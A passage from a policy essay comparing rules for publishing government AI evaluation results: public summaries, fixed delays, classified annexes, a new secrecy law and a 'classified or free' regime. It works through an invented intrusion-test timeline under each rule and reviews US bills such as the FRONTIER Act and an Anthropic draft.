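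Legislators who read the annex cannot discuss it in public, and officials can move embarrassing findings into it. Lawmakers usually address these weaknesses by specifying in the law what the unclassified part must contain. For AI evaluations, Congress could require that part to include the name of every model tested after its release, the verdict and the number of tasks.

Reporting to Congress may also be politically achievable. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of bipartisan support for requiring AI incidents to be reported to Congress. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong, so Congress would still need a separate provision for test results.

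### A new secrecy law for AI testing

A law based on the 2002 FOIA exemption for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information would exempt from FOIA what AI developers voluntarily give CAISSI (formerly CAISI), such as model designs, internal test results and descriptions of safeguards. Developers could then be more candid.

Such a law could easily protect too much. A developer might send its worst results to the government because the law would keep the government's copy secret.

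Supporters can point out that the 2002 law protects what a company submits, but not the same information if an agency obtains it independently. An AI law with the same limit could protect the developer's confidential design without covering the government's own verdict and score. Congress would need to exclude the verdict and score explicitly, because the government cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

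### Either classified or free

The last option is modeled on NSDD-189, President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research. Officials would decide before each test whether to classify its results. They could restrict publication of unclassified results only where a statute allowed it. An informal instruction like the one CAISI reportedly received in June would break this rule.

This option is the simplest and the hardest for officials to evade quietly, because classifying a result takes a formal decision. But officials with only two choices may classify a whole report to protect one paragraph. If they leave the report unclassified, no rule would stop an evaluator from publishing an unpatched flaw.

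Supporters can reply that responsible evaluators already wait for patches before publishing, without being ordered to, and that laws on trade secrets and exports would still apply. This is fairly convincing for experienced testing units, but it depends on everyone involved using good judgment.

### Who decides, and who can object

The table sets out likely terms for each option. Where a proposal leaves something open, the entry follows the closest existing rule.

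| Rule | Who decides | Ground for withholding | How long | Who can object | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication by default | The evaluator or agency | A specific danger, such as an unpatched flaw | Until the danger passes | A requester, in court, if a statute creates the duty | Whoever made the rule |
| Public summary | The evaluator, after hearing the developer | Security, legal privilege, commercial secrets or another party's confidence | As long as the agreement allows | The developer and the evaluator, but not readers | The parties, or the legislature if a law requires the summary |
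| Fixed delay | Whoever sets the deadline | None needed before the deadline | A set period, such as 90 days | The developer or agency can ask for more time | Whoever made the rule |
| Classified annex | An official with authority to classify | Identifiable damage to national security | Until a date or event that the official sets | Anyone can request a declassification review | Congress |
| New secrecy law | The agency that receives the information | The definition in the statute | Indefinitely, unless the statute sets a limit | A FOIA requester, in court | Congress |
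| Classified or free | An official with authority to classify, before the test | Identifiable damage to national security | Until a date or event that the official sets | Anyone can request a declassification review | The president, if the rule is a directive |

Under a voluntary summary, the developer and the evaluator can argue over a redaction, but a reader, such as a hospital that wants to know what was removed, has no right to challenge it. A statute could give readers that right. It would also prevent the developer and the evaluator from weakening the rule when they next renegotiate.

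### The same test under four rules

The invented network-intrusion test shows how much the choice of rule affects who learns what. Suppose a government unit finishes the test on day 0. The developer has already announced the model and launches it on day 60. The makers of the two flawed programs ship patches on day 90, and most users have installed them by day 153.

Under the summary rule, the developer has 14 days to review the report and persuades the unit to withhold the score until launch. Under the annex rule, the unit's next report to Congress is due on day 180.

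| Rule | The public | The software makers | Congress | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Verdict on day 14, score on day 60, flaws after day 153 | Flaws on day 0 | The public version on the same days, and the rest if it asks | The same as the public |
| 90-day delay | Everything on day 90 | Flaws on day 0, through a private warning | Everything on day 90, or earlier if it asks | Everything on day 90 |
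| Classified annex | Verdict on day 180 | Flaws on day 0, if officials leave them unclassified | Everything on day 180 | Verdict on day 180 |
| Classified or free, if officials leave the results unclassified | Possibly everything on day 0 | Flaws on day 0 | Possibly everything on day 0 | Possibly everything on day 0 |
| Classified or free, if officials classify the results | Nothing | Flaws only after officials approve a warning | The results if it asks, in a secure room | Nothing |

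The 90-day delay is too long for the model's score, which customers can't see for the first 30 days the model is on sale. It is too short for the flaws, which attackers can read about 63 days before most users are safe. Publishing everything on day 90 also spoils the 50 tasks for later tests.

The annex gives Congress the fullest account, but customers don't get even a verdict until 120 days after launch. Under the last rule, rivals may learn the score 60 days before launch if officials leave the results unclassified.

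The summary works best in this example, largely because each restricted detail has its own end date. If the agreement had let the developer redact the score indefinitely, customers might never have seen it. An exit clause would have let the developer reduce the whole publication to the test's purpose and dates.

Adding features of the other rules would strengthen the summary rule. The unit could publish the score at launch or on a fixed date, whichever came first, so that a developer could not hide a result by keeping the model for internal use. It could also send the full report to a congressional committee on day 14, when the public received the verdict, so that legislators could check whether the redactions were reasonable while the result was still useful.

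### Bills in Congress

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan (D) and Jay Obernolte (R) introduced in 2026. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, it would turn much of California's and New York's approach into federal law. Developers would publish redacted safety frameworks and model reports, and would report incidents and the risks of using models internally.

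A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would enforce the FRONTIER Act, and CAISSI would have no part in enforcement. The Act would also permanently override state laws on the same subject. thezvi objects that if the under secretary chose not to act, nobody else could enforce the rules. Developers could then publish less than California now requires.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and the text leaked in September. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic wanted common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* says the draft would also let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's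 assessment supported the request.

Critics said the draft would override too much state law. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further. Such a law would preserve California's publication rule.

Even a strong duty to publish may produce uninformative reports. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has one safety framework written to comply with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. A developer could likewise write one set of test reports to comply with the law and rely on another internally. Amodei's proposals partly address this problem, because evaluators inside the company could compare what it publishes with what it knows.

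A separate bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill is mainly meant to stop developers from building such systems, so it is not a substitute for a rule on publishing tests of permitted models.

Any of these bills not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

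Wiblin suggests adding AI provisions to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway. A publication duty for CAISSI could be short enough to add to such a bill. It could require CAISSI to publish the verdict, the score and the basic test conditions for every released model it evaluates, and to give Congress its reasons for withholding anything. A law that placed duties only on developers would leave the White House free to keep the government's own results private.
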